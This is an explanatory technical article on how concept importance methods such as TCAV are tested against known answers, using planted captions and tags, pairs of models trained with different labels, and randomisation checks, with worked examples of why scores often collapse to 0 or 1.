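# Testing concept importance methods against known answers: planted signals, controlled models and randomisation checks

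## What a concept importance score claims and how it can be wrong

Concept importance methods estimate how much a trained machine-learning model relies on a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as stripes, the colour red or a text tag in the corner of a hospital scan. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. For example, TCAV can test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" output, and it gives the result as a number between 0 and 1.

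A concept importance score is hard to check because nobody wrote down the rules that an ordinary classifier follows, so there is no known right answer to compare the score with. To test a scoring method, researchers have to build models for which they know the right answer or find an independent way to measure it.

### From example images to a score

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for an image is that layer's activations. If the layer has 512 units, each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

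TCAV looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to the concept. The user collects example images of the concept (striped things, say) and a set of random images, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. In one experiment Kim and colleagues made do with 30 pictures per concept. The user then fits a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary with the concept images on one side and the random ones on the other. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$. As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, put it, the fit picks the vector $v$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

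$$\sum_j L\big(y_j,\; f_l(x_j)\cdot v + b\big),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for concept images and 0 for random ones, and $L$ is a penalty for classifying an image wrongly. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept side. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The network itself stays as it was throughout.

Next comes the effect on the output. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that turns layer $l$'s activations into the raw output for class $k$. Its gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast that output changes as each activation rises. The conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$, for image $x$, is

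$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l,$$

which is the rate at which the class output changes when the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the layer has only two units. Two striped photographs have activations (5, 11) and (11, 3), and two random photographs have (1, 8) and (7, 0). Each striped point is one of the random points plus (4, 3), and the best boundary is perpendicular to that vector. Dividing the vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6). Let the zebra output be $h(a_1,a_2) = 2a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$. The gradient is $(2, -a_2)$, so the sensitivity is $1.6 - 0.6a_2$. Four zebra photographs whose second activation is 0, 1, 2 and 5 have sensitivities of 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 and −1.4.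 Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A score of 0.75 means only that, for three quarters of these zebra photographs, pushing this layer's activations very slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra output. The score does not depend on the size of the rise, so dividing $h$ by 1,000 would leave the score at 0.75. Kim and colleagues noted that one could instead use a measure that takes account of magnitude.

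The score also doesn't show whether the user has thought of the right concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that outputs the exclusive-or of many independent yes-or-no features, so that flipping any one feature flips the output. Someone who knows all the features but one can only guess the output.

### The significance test

Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, yield a CAV, and a meaningless CAV can have a high score by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They accept the concept as related to the class only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that the mean score is 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when they test several hypotheses. The released code instead compares the scores with those of random CAVs, as Schrouff, Baur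 and colleagues noted in *Best of both worlds* (2021) after consulting Kim and colleagues.

An irrelevant concept can score far from 0.5, even though that is the natural value for a direction as likely to raise the output as to lower it. In the two-unit layer, for example, the output $h = -3a_1 + 4a_2$ has a gradient exactly perpendicular to the CAV (0.8, 0.6), so stripes have no effect. A new batch of random photographs would tilt the CAV a little. A tilt to (0.81, 0.586) makes the sensitivity about −0.08 for every image and the score 0, while a tilt to (0.79, 0.613) makes the sensitivity about +0.08 for every image and the score 1. Schrouff and colleagues observed this pattern in trained networks, where irrelevant concepts typically scored 0 or 1.

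In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random images grows. The variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking, because sensitivities near zero keep changing sign however little the CAV's direction varies. They propose averaging the scores from many runs, each with a modest number of random images.

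*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the score by replacing each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the two tilted CAVs above would score about 0.47 and 0.53 instead of 0 and 1. The paper shows that, under a Gaussian model of the CAVs, a single CAV fitted on all the images, with a suitable $\alpha$, matches the mean of the averaged runs with no larger variance. By this analysis, splitting the images over many runs is unnecessary.

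The original test is also fairly easy to pass. Even if the scores jump between 0 and 1, the standard error of the mean over 500 runs is only about 0.022, so a mean score of 0.56 counts as significant. Every run uses the same concept images, so repeating the test cannot reveal a fault in them. If most of the striped photographs happen to show clothing, all 500 CAVs will point partly towards clothing.

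### Encoded and relied on

It is easy to confuse whether a layer encodes a concept with whether the model relies on it. A layer encodes a concept if someone can detect the concept from the layer's activations, and the accuracy of the CAV's classifier on new images measures this. The model relies on the concept if changing the concept changes the prediction. Schnoor and colleagues use the CAV's accuracy for the first question and conceptual sensitivity for the second. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) also treat the two questions separately in *Explaining Explainability*.

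Schrouff and colleagues give a clear example of a network that encodes a concept but does not use it. They trained a small network to tell vertical from horizontal bars in noisy images. The bars were red or green, and colour was unrelated to orientation. In all three layers, CAVs for colour separated red from green perfectly on images not used to fit them. Yet changing only a bar's colour moved the predicted probability by 0.0011 on average.

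Activations can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as leftover information from earlier processing, which no later step uses. Classifiers can even read concepts from the activations of an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on BERT, a language model, with fully random weights. A simple classifier on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy.

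A concept can also affect a model's answer when a linear classifier can decode it only weakly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. They then copied the activations for one shape from a two-shape image into the model's run on a one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although a linear classifier could only weakly decode the count from those activations. In the final layers, the classifier decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. The design partly explains the final-layer result, because a standard model of this type computes its answer from a separate summary token, so the shapes' activations at the very last layer cannot affect the output. The middle-layer result has no such explanation and is more troubling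 for anyone who screens concepts by how well a CAV classifies.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a concept that the method reports as important although the model does not rely on it. A false negative is a concept that the method reports as unimportant although the model relies on it. Both definitions need a threshold for reliance, because a value of 0.0011 is not zero, but few people would call it reliance.

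TCAV's significance test gave a false positive for colour in two of the three layers of the bar-orientation network. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs, which were consistently skewed in one direction.

Entanglement can also cause false positives. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it represents a second concept besides the one it is labelled with. For example, a vector labelled "striped" may also point towards "red". If the model's fire-engine output depends on red, stripes may get a high score for fire engines.

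False negatives have had less attention, but they are easy to construct from the formula. If a concept raises the output for half of a class's images and lowers it for the other half, the score is 0.5, the same as for a concept with no effect. A concept will also have a poor CAV if a flat boundary cannot separate it at the chosen layer, and the count in Huang and Chang's middle layers is probably an example. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a score of 0 is ambiguous too, because it can mean either that the concept lowers the output or that the sensitivity is exactly zero.

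Taking magnitudes into account would fix only some of this, because sensitivity is a slope at a single point. Schrouff and colleagues note that a steep slope may lead to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

### Why a plausible explanation proves little

A plausible score is weak evidence that a concept importance method works. If TCAV reports that stripes matter to the zebra class, the result is plausible, but we would expect the same result from a method that merely returns familiar associations. Plausibility is an even worse guide when a model relies on something unexpected, which is when the method is most useful. For example, if a medical model relies on a hospital's text tag, the correct explanation will look odd.

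Researchers in this area distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020).

The strongest evidence that an explanation can look convincing without reflecting what the model used comes from saliency maps, images meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some of these maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model or training data. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps whether a network relied on an image or on a caption planted in it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing,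 and rated themselves very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests training methods that steer models towards evidence people consider relevant. One method made models more robust to a change in a planted shortcut, but the measured fidelity of their explanations fell.

### Where the right answer comes from

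Ground truth, in what follows, means the model's actual reliance on a concept, known by construction or measured independently of the method under test. Researchers obtain it in several ways:

- They plant a signal, such as a caption or watermark, in the training images and choose how often it agrees with the label. A planted signal gives the model something to rely on without forcing it to, so they also have to measure accuracy on images without the signal. Kim and colleagues call the result an approximated ground truth for this reason.
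- They train two models on the same images with different labels, for example one on the colour of the bars and one on their orientation. A concept that defines the label for one model is irrelevant to the other, and its score should differ accordingly.
- They edit an input so that only the concept changes, which gives a counterfactual pair, and measure how far the prediction moves. This works for models that nobody built for the purpose, provided the edit really does leave everything else alone.
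- They generate images for which they can compute the concept's direction in a layer, for instance by subtracting the activations of a clean image from those of the same image with a watermark. The comparison then tests the CAV itself, before any score enters.

Randomisation checks don't require anyone to know the correct explanation. Adebayo and colleagues replace a model's trained weights with random ones, or train it on shuffled labels, and look at whether the explanation changes. (A related check shuffles which images count as showing the concept.) If the explanation stays the same after what the model learned has been destroyed, the method is useless for any task that depends on the model. But a method can pass without being correct. A program that scrambled a network's weights into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 would have an output unrelated to stripes, yet it would pass because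 the number would change after each randomisation.

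## Captions and tags planted in training images

A word written on a photograph is a convenient planted signal. If every cab in the training set has "cab" written underneath it, a network can learn to classify cabs from the vehicle, the word or both. An experimenter can later remove or change the word to find out which. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way in the 2018 published version of their paper. A group at the Politecnico di Milano later repeated the test with the same classes but a different measure of the right answer. TCAV does well by the first measure and poorly by the second, so how well it works depends on which measure better captures the network's reliance on a concept.

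### The caption experiment of 2018

Kim and colleagues chose three arbitrary classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and wrote a caption at the bottom of each picture. The noise parameter $p$ is used here to mean the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaces the correct caption. In their example, every caption is correct at $p = 0$, and each picture has a 30% chance of getting a random word at $p = 0.3$. They define $p$ as controlling the probability that the caption "agrees with the image class", which contradicts the example, but the example is clearly what they meant.

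If most of the replacement words are like "rabbit", which names none of the three classes, then a picture captioned "cab" almost certainly shows a cab at any noise level below 1. Noise therefore reduces the number of pictures captioned with a class name, but hardly makes those captions less reliable. At $p = 0.3$, a network that used only captions would get 70% of the training pictures right and could guess a third of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. To do better, it would have to learn something about the pictures. At $p = 0$ it could reach 100% without learning anything about them, and at $p = 1$ the captions would be useless.

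Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different value of $p$. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions and used it as an approximate ground truth. If accuracy stayed high, they took the network to be using the picture, and if it dropped, the caption.

TCAV needs a CAV for each of the two cues. The image CAVs used pictures of each class as concept examples. The caption CAVs used captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption randomly shuffled, which destroys the object but leaves the word readable. How well this isolates the caption depends on the negative examples. If those are ordinary photographs, a linear classifier could separate the two sets by detecting scrambled pixels, without using the word.

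Kim and colleagues report different results for cabs and cucumbers. For cabs, caption-free accuracy was high in all four networks, so the picture mattered more than the caption at every noise level, even at $p = 0$, where the caption was always correct. The TCAV score for the image concept was also high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both caption-free accuracy and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with the noise level. The rise in accuracy suggests that the networks relied on the caption when it was dependable and on the picture when it was not.

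Kim and colleagues conclude that the TCAV scores closely match the ground truth. They show the match in plots and give no error rate or correlation. It isn't obvious what an error rate would mean here, since an accuracy and a share of positive sensitivities are different quantities, even though both lie between 0 and 1. One can still compare their order. The cab results don't test the order much, because a method that always reported the picture as important would have passed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the cucumbers, where four scores rose along with four accuracies. If the scores were unrelated to the accuracies, this would happen one time in 24. That is decent evidence that TCAV responds to something real, but the test is small, with one trained network at each noise level.

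The cab result also shows why the experimenters had to measure the network's reliance on the caption instead of inferring it from the noise level. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) retell the experiment and assume that a network trained at $p = 0$ must depend on the caption. They therefore favour SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image, because its map for a cab highlights the caption most strongly. By Kim and colleagues' measurement, that network relied much more on the picture than on the caption, so the SmoothGrad map is misleading.

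### Saliency maps and the missing comparison

Kim and colleagues used two of these networks, the ones trained at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, for the saliency study described earlier. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The maps came from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Each person did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of class and method. In each task they saw four images with their maps, then rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and also rated their confidence. Because the questions mentioned the caption, participants had more help than a user who has no reason to suspect a hospital tag.

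Fifty participants did six tasks each and were right 52% of the time. The standard error for 300 judgements is about 3 percentage points, so this is indistinguishable from chance. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right concept, the other did not. For cabs at $p = 0$, people rated the caption as more important, although the network relied more on the picture. Some of the maps therefore misled people, and a user who saw only one kind of map could not have told whether it was misleading.

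Kim and colleagues compared participants' readings of the saliency maps with plots of the TCAV scores, but no participants used TCAV scores to judge the same networks.

However, Yeh and colleagues write in their 2022 review that users could "almost always" identify the right model when they had TCAV scores. They give no number, and the 2018 paper they cite describes no such condition. Kim is an author of both works, so the remark may come from an experiment that the paper left out, but the claim has no support until someone publishes the figures. The review also reports 52% of users where the paper reports 52% of answers, and it describes one of the two networks as dependent on the text and the other on the object, which is not what the paper found for cabs.

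It is also unclear how much a group shown TCAV scores would have added. A person who sees a score of 0.9 for the picture and 0.2 for the caption only has to notice which number is larger, so people would be right about as often as the scores are. The study is good evidence that these saliency maps are hard to read, but TCAV's accuracy has to be judged from the plots.

### Tags that contradict the picture

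In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) changed both the planted signal and the way of measuring reliance. They tested their own method, also called Visual-TCAV, against TCAV. Their method computes the CAV as the average activations of the concept images minus those of the negative examples, and uses this vector to map where in an image the layer responds to the concept. It then applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations to estimate how much each one contributed to the class output. The concept's attribution is the sum of the contributions that match the concept in those places. Unlike a TCAV score, this attribution depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction.

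De Santis and colleagues tagged images with letters in coloured squares, each with a random size and position, using a purple Z for zebras, a magenta T for taxis and a cyan C for cucumbers. They trained five small networks on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images had a tag. The tags were always correct in training.

The ground truth came from testing each network on images that all carried a wrong tag. Taxis got the Z, cucumbers got the T and zebras got the C, with 200 images per class. A network that still classified most of these images correctly relied more on the object than on the tag, while one that mostly failed relied more on the tag.

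Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers. The networks mistook most of them for taxis, so the T had become a strong cue even when only a fraction of the training images had tags. The attributions for the cucumber concept and the T tag closely followed this pattern. The attribution for the zebra concept rose and fell with accuracy on zebras, and the attribution for the C tag moved in the opposite direction, as it should.

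The Z tag is the most informative case because the networks unexpectedly made little use of it, even though it matched its class as reliably as the other two tags did. The network trained with tags on every image classified anything without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not a Z was present. Visual-TCAV gave the Z tag an attribution of nearly zero for this network. TCAV also passed this check, which is fairly demanding because a method that only detected correlations between tags and labels in the training data would have given the Z tag a high value.

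De Santis and colleagues drew the tags themselves, so they knew which pixels each tag covered. For the same network, they compared these pixels with the regions that the concept map highlighted, on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap. The average overlap was 0.43 for the C, 0.45 for the T and 0 for the Z. This supports the claim that the CAVs for C and T had captured the tags rather than something that occurred with them, but a map of where a layer encodes a tag cannot show that the network relies on it.

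The evidence for taxis is weaker. The taxis in the test set had the Z tag, and since the networks barely used the Z, these images were close to untagged taxis. High accuracy on them shows that a network could recognise a taxi, but not whether the taxi would have outweighed a tag that the network did use. As in the 2018 experiment, the reported agreement consists of curves that move together, with one network per condition and no correlation coefficients.

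TCAV gave the right results for the networks trained with no tags and with tags on every image. For the first, it showed high sensitivity to the objects and none to the tags, and for the second, it showed sensitivity to the T and the C but not the Z. It did badly on the networks in between. The scores for the objects were very similar in all the networks except the one trained with tags on every image, although accuracy on the wrongly tagged images differed widely. The C tag had almost the same score in the networks trained with 25%, 75% and 100% of images tagged, although accuracy on zebras with a C fell as that percentage rose.

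The published version of 2026 keeps this comparison and adds a repeat of the saliency study with an AI model, GPT-5, as the judge. GPT-5 saw explanations of 60 images of cucumbers and taxis, for both the network trained without tags and the one trained with tags on every image. It had to name the more important concept or answer that it could not tell. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM (a saliency method that weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients) and 66% with integrated gradients.

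This includes the matching group that the 2018 study lacked, but for Visual-TCAV and not for TCAV. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-5 received a separate explanation for each of the two concepts with Visual-TCAV, including its attribution and some example images, but only a single heat map with the other methods. De Santis and colleagues also counted "can't tell" as a wrong answer, and GPT-5 gave that answer for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps. When it chose a concept from a Grad-CAM map, it was right about 84% of the time. Even so, 66% and 84% are much higher than the 52% of 2018. It is hard to say why, because the networks, signals and judges all differ.

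### What accuracy without the caption measures

De Santis and colleagues also report accuracy on images without tags, the measure that Kim and colleagues used. It was 96.5%, 96.2%, 96.2%, 95.2% and 36.2% for the five networks. By this measure, the first four networks relied on the objects equally, so TCAV was correct to give them nearly equal scores, although the same scores were a failure by the wrong-tag measure. The two measures lead to different verdicts on TCAV because of redundancy.

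Suppose a network's output for each class is 3 if the picture shows that class, plus 5 if the caption names it. A picture of a cucumber without a caption gets 3 for cucumber and 0 for every other class, so the network classifies it correctly. With the caption "cab", the same picture gets 3 for cucumber and 5 for cab, so the network classifies it as a cab. If the two weights are swapped, so that the picture counts for 5 and the caption for 3, the network classifies both images correctly. Both networks are 100% accurate on images without captions, although the caption overrules the picture only in the first.

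TCAV can't tell these two networks apart either. If the layer has a separate direction for each cue, moving along either direction raises the output for every image, so both cues score 1 in both networks. A measure that uses magnitudes would give 3 and 5 for the first network, and 5 and 3 for the second. This difference is probably why Visual-TCAV could follow the changes between 25% and 75% tagged images when TCAV could not. It also makes the agreement that Kim and colleagues found less impressive. Caption-free accuracy shows whether the picture is enough for a correct answer, and a TCAV score shows whether more of the concept would raise the output, but neither measures how much the picture contributes to the output when the caption is also present.

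A drop in accuracy on caption-free images can also overstate how much a network relied on captions, because such images may be unlike anything in the training set. Every training image in the 2018 experiment had a word on it, either the right one or a random one. A network that lost accuracy without the word may have relied on it, or may have handled the unfamiliar images poorly.

Mucsányi and colleagues call this problem missingness bias. In one of their examples, researchers blocked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a standard image classifier labelled the result a crossword puzzle. The grid of blank squares had added information to the image. They suggest blurring a region or filling it with plausible content instead, but each method has settings that can affect the result.

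The last of De Santis and colleagues' networks was trained only on tagged images, and it treated the absence of a C or a T as the sign of a zebra. Its accuracy on untagged images was 36.2%, close to the 33.3% that a network would get by calling every image a zebra. Such a network gets untagged zebras right almost every time. Anyone who looked only at the zebra class would conclude that the network recognised zebras from the picture, when it may have needed only the absence of those tags.

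The table below gives invented accuracies for four networks on three classes, where guessing gives 33%. These figures show how the two problems can combine and what further tests would add.

| Invented network | Caption removed | Wrong caption | Right caption, scrambled picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses only the picture | 95% | 95% | 33% |
| B: uses both, and the caption prevails | 95% | 10% | 95% |
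| C: uses only the caption | 33% | 2% | 95% |
| D: uses only the picture, but copes badly with a missing caption | 60% | 95% | 33% |

The first column alone wrongly suggests that A and B rely on the picture equally and that D relies partly on the caption. The second column separates B from A and shows that the content of the caption makes no difference to D. The third column shows that the caption alone is enough for B, so B's two cues are redundant. If TCAV gave the picture a high score in A, B and D, its score for D would be correct but would look like an error when judged against the first column.

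Testing with wrong captions shows which cue has more influence when the two conflict, but not how much more. In the additive example, a caption contributing 5 would outweigh a picture contributing either 3 or 1, so accuracy would be zero in both cases. Wrong captions also create combinations that may not have appeared in training, since no training image in the Visual-TCAV experiment had a wrong tag. They also test only cues that the network uses, as the taxis with a Z showed.

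For networks like those of 2018, a simple improvement is to replace the caption with a random word instead of deleting it. The caption "rabbit" under a picture of a cucumber gives no hint of the class, and every network with $p$ above 0 was trained on many such pictures. A drop in accuracy would then be much easier to attribute to the loss of the caption's meaning. The network with $p = 0$ would still be a problem, because it was trained only on correct captions.

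Even a careful caption test uses an artificial cue. A letter in a coloured square looks the same in every image and is unrelated to the object next to it, so a CAV can probably capture it more easily than the concepts users care about. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, object that known-answer tests have so far depended on planted artificial signals. Without planting any signals, they trained 16 skin-image classifiers to detect one clinical feature each, such as regression structures or a lesion's pigment network, and paired the training images so that the other features were nearly balanced. The feature labels came from another model's predictions, not from doctors.

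TCAV identified the right feature in 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed on all four that used a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and on one of the other twelve. The criterion for success was stricter than in the caption experiment, because the right feature had to have the highest average score of all the features tested, and differ significantly from random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. Even so, the result suggests that real visual features are harder to identify with TCAV than one would expect from the 2018 plots, at least in some types of network.

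## Pairs of models trained on the same images with different labels

Researchers can also train two networks on the same images with different labels. Suppose every image shows an object in front of a scene, such as a dog in a bedroom, and one network learns to name the object and the other the scene. The dog should matter a lot to the object network and hardly at all to the scene network. A concept importance method that gives dogs about the same score in both networks has failed, even though nobody knows exactly what either score should be.

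### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM for this purpose. They took 10 kinds of object, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, from one photo collection and pasted them at random positions onto 10 kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms, from another. BAM has 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations, or 100,000 in all, so the object gives no information about the scene. They also left out scenes that already contained one of the objects.

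They trained one ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the object labels and another on the scene labels. They then tested both networks with half of the content missing:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two low figures follow from the design. No network could beat the 10% expected from guessing when the object it must name isn't in the image and the scene gives no hint of it. The 93.1% and 95.5% figures are more informative because they show that neither network needs the part of the image that is irrelevant to its labels. BAM also avoids the redundancy that made the caption experiments hard to interpret, since only one of the two cues predicts the label.

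To turn this into a test, Yang and Kim defined the model contrast score. If $G_C(f)$ is the importance that a method assigns to concept $C$ in model $f$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MCS}_C = G_C(f_1) - G_C(f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the model that should rely on the concept more. For TCAV, $G_C$ is the TCAV score. For a saliency map, it is the average brightness inside the object's outline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

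TCAV had the largest contrast between the object and scene networks, just ahead of Grad-CAM, followed by the other saliency methods. This comparison is somewhat biased towards TCAV, which can have a larger contrast without being more accurate. A TCAV score is a share of images and can easily reach 0 or 1, whereas the average brightness of a region is usually well below that of its brightest pixel.

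Yang and Kim's method of computing TCAV scores is also slightly awkward for this test. They calculated a score at each of several layers, discarded the layers that failed a significance test, and averaged the rest. Any score for dogs in the scene network therefore comes only from layers that passed the significance test. If TCAV had correctly found dogs irrelevant at every layer, there would have been no scores to average.

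### A dog in more and more scenes

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks for which the dog was informative to different degrees. In the first training set, every bamboo forest had a dog and no other scene did. In the second, two kinds of scene had dogs, and so on up to all ten. The more scenes have dogs, the less a dog reveals about the scene. To check how much each network relied on the dog, they measured its accuracy on bamboo forests with and without one:

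| Kinds of scene with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Drop (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

TCAV and Grad-CAM followed the drop in accuracy closely, and TCAV had the highest correlation with it. The other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation, a saliency method that modifies how gradients pass backwards through the network, highlighted the dog's edges whether or not the dog affected the model's prediction.

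A correlation doesn't depend on a method's scale, so this is better evidence for TCAV than its large contrast. But the series is less finely graded than intended. The drop is between 14 and 21 points for the first six networks and roughly zero for the last four. A method that gave the first six networks one score and the rest a lower score would correlate with these drops at 0.97. Even a score that fell by the same amount at every step would reach 0.87. The experiment shows that TCAV can distinguish networks that use the dog from networks that don't, but not that it can measure how much they use it.

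Results from a newer series of models are less favourable to CAVs. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on photographs of skin lesions. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the melanoma images, with the proportion ranging from 0% to 90% across the series, and examined all ten networks with the same test images. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. At the output, the lens's share of ICON importance rose from about 0% to 43% over the series. Scores based on two kinds of CAV differed only subtly and inconsistently between the clean network and the one trained with lenses in 40% of melanoma images.

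Rane and colleagues also tested the clean network on sets of images in which the lens and melanoma occurred together increasingly often. This network had never seen a lens in training, so it could not have learned to use it as a shortcut. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, but the CAV scores stayed high. BAM would not reveal this kind of false positive, because its objects and scenes are unrelated in both the training and test images. In test images from a hospital archive, concepts and diagnoses will usually be related.

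### Red and green bars

BAM's photographs are complicated enough that a network might use an object in some unforeseen way. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much simpler dataset, now known as BARS. Each image contains a single bar, which is red or green and horizontal or vertical. In the balanced version, colour and orientation are unrelated. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to recognise orientation on this version and reported that TCAV correctly gave colour an importance of zero. Another version, in which colour and orientation are correlated, is more useful for tests that edit the input.

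Schrouff and colleagues got a different result in 2021. TCAV marked colour as significant in two of the three layers of the orientation network described earlier, although that network hardly responded to a change of colour.

The direction of the supposed effect also varied between layers. Moving the activations from red towards green raised the output for "vertical" in the first two layers and lowered it in the third. Users who each looked at only one layer could have confidently reached opposite conclusions about green bars.

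Schrouff and colleagues also trained a second network to recognise colour. Every layer of the orientation network encodes colour, but the colour network hardly encodes orientation. The CAVs for orientation in its three layers had areas under the ROC curve of 59%, 54% and 51%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. This is probably because colour is available directly from the pixel values, while orientation depends on how the pixels are arranged and a network has to learn to extract it. Discarding CAVs that classify badly would therefore guard against false positives for orientation in the colour network, but not for colour in the orientation network.

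### Why the score is 0 or 1

The false positives are easiest to understand at the last layer before the output. There, the raw output for class $k$ is just a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k.$$

The gradient of this function is $w_k$, whatever the activations are. The conceptual sensitivity is therefore the same for every image:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k \cdot v_C = w_k \cdot v_C.$$

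The directional derivative has the same sign for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 if $w_k \cdot v_C$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A single CAV can never give the neutral score of 0.5.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, state this result as a theorem and note that it usually applies at the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image classifier. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a concept matters, but they use it to save time, replacing a separate gradient calculation for every image with one multiplication of two vectors.

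To see what it does to a pair of models, suppose that the last layer has two units in both BARS networks. The first is higher for vertical bars and the second is higher for green bars. The CAV for "vertical" is (1, 0) and the CAV for "green" is (0, 1). Training rarely makes a useless weight exactly zero, so let the orientation network compute its "vertical" output with weights (5, 0.01) and let the colour network compute its "green" output with weights (−0.01, 5). The sensitivities and scores are then:

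| Concept | Orientation network: sensitivity | TCAV | Colour network: sensitivity | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 5 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Green | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the orientation network, green gets the same score as vertical, although green's weight is 500 times smaller. The model contrast score is 1 for vertical and 0 for green, although the two networks are almost mirror images. Both contrasts are wrong if the ideal is 0.5, which is 1 for the relevant concept minus 0.5 for the irrelevant one.

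As in the earlier example with stripes, a slight tilt of the CAV can flip the score for green. Just over a tenth of a degree towards "horizontal" is enough. But if the green examples happen to include slightly more vertical bars than the images they are compared with, most of the CAVs may tilt towards "vertical", and green will pass the significance test easily.

Aslam and colleagues tested whether neckties mattered to an Inception network's output for "not blond". At the layer just before average pooling, 30 CAVs fitted in the standard way gave a mean score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, exactly what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give. The mean was close to neutral even though no individual score was. When they computed the CAV as a difference of averages, as Visual-TCAV does, all 30 scores were 1. These scores are more stable, but an effect can have a consistent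 sign and still be negligible.

Earlier layers are not strictly linear, so their scores can take other values, but they are often still 0 or 1. BARS networks use units that output either zero or a weighted sum, so two images that activate the same units have the same gradient. If most images of vertical bars activate similar sets of units, their sensitivities will mostly have the same sign. This probably explains why Schrouff and colleagues also saw scores of 0 or 1 for irrelevant concepts outside the last layer. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran TCAV on their skin-image classifiers with the default settings of Captum, a widely used software library, where 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

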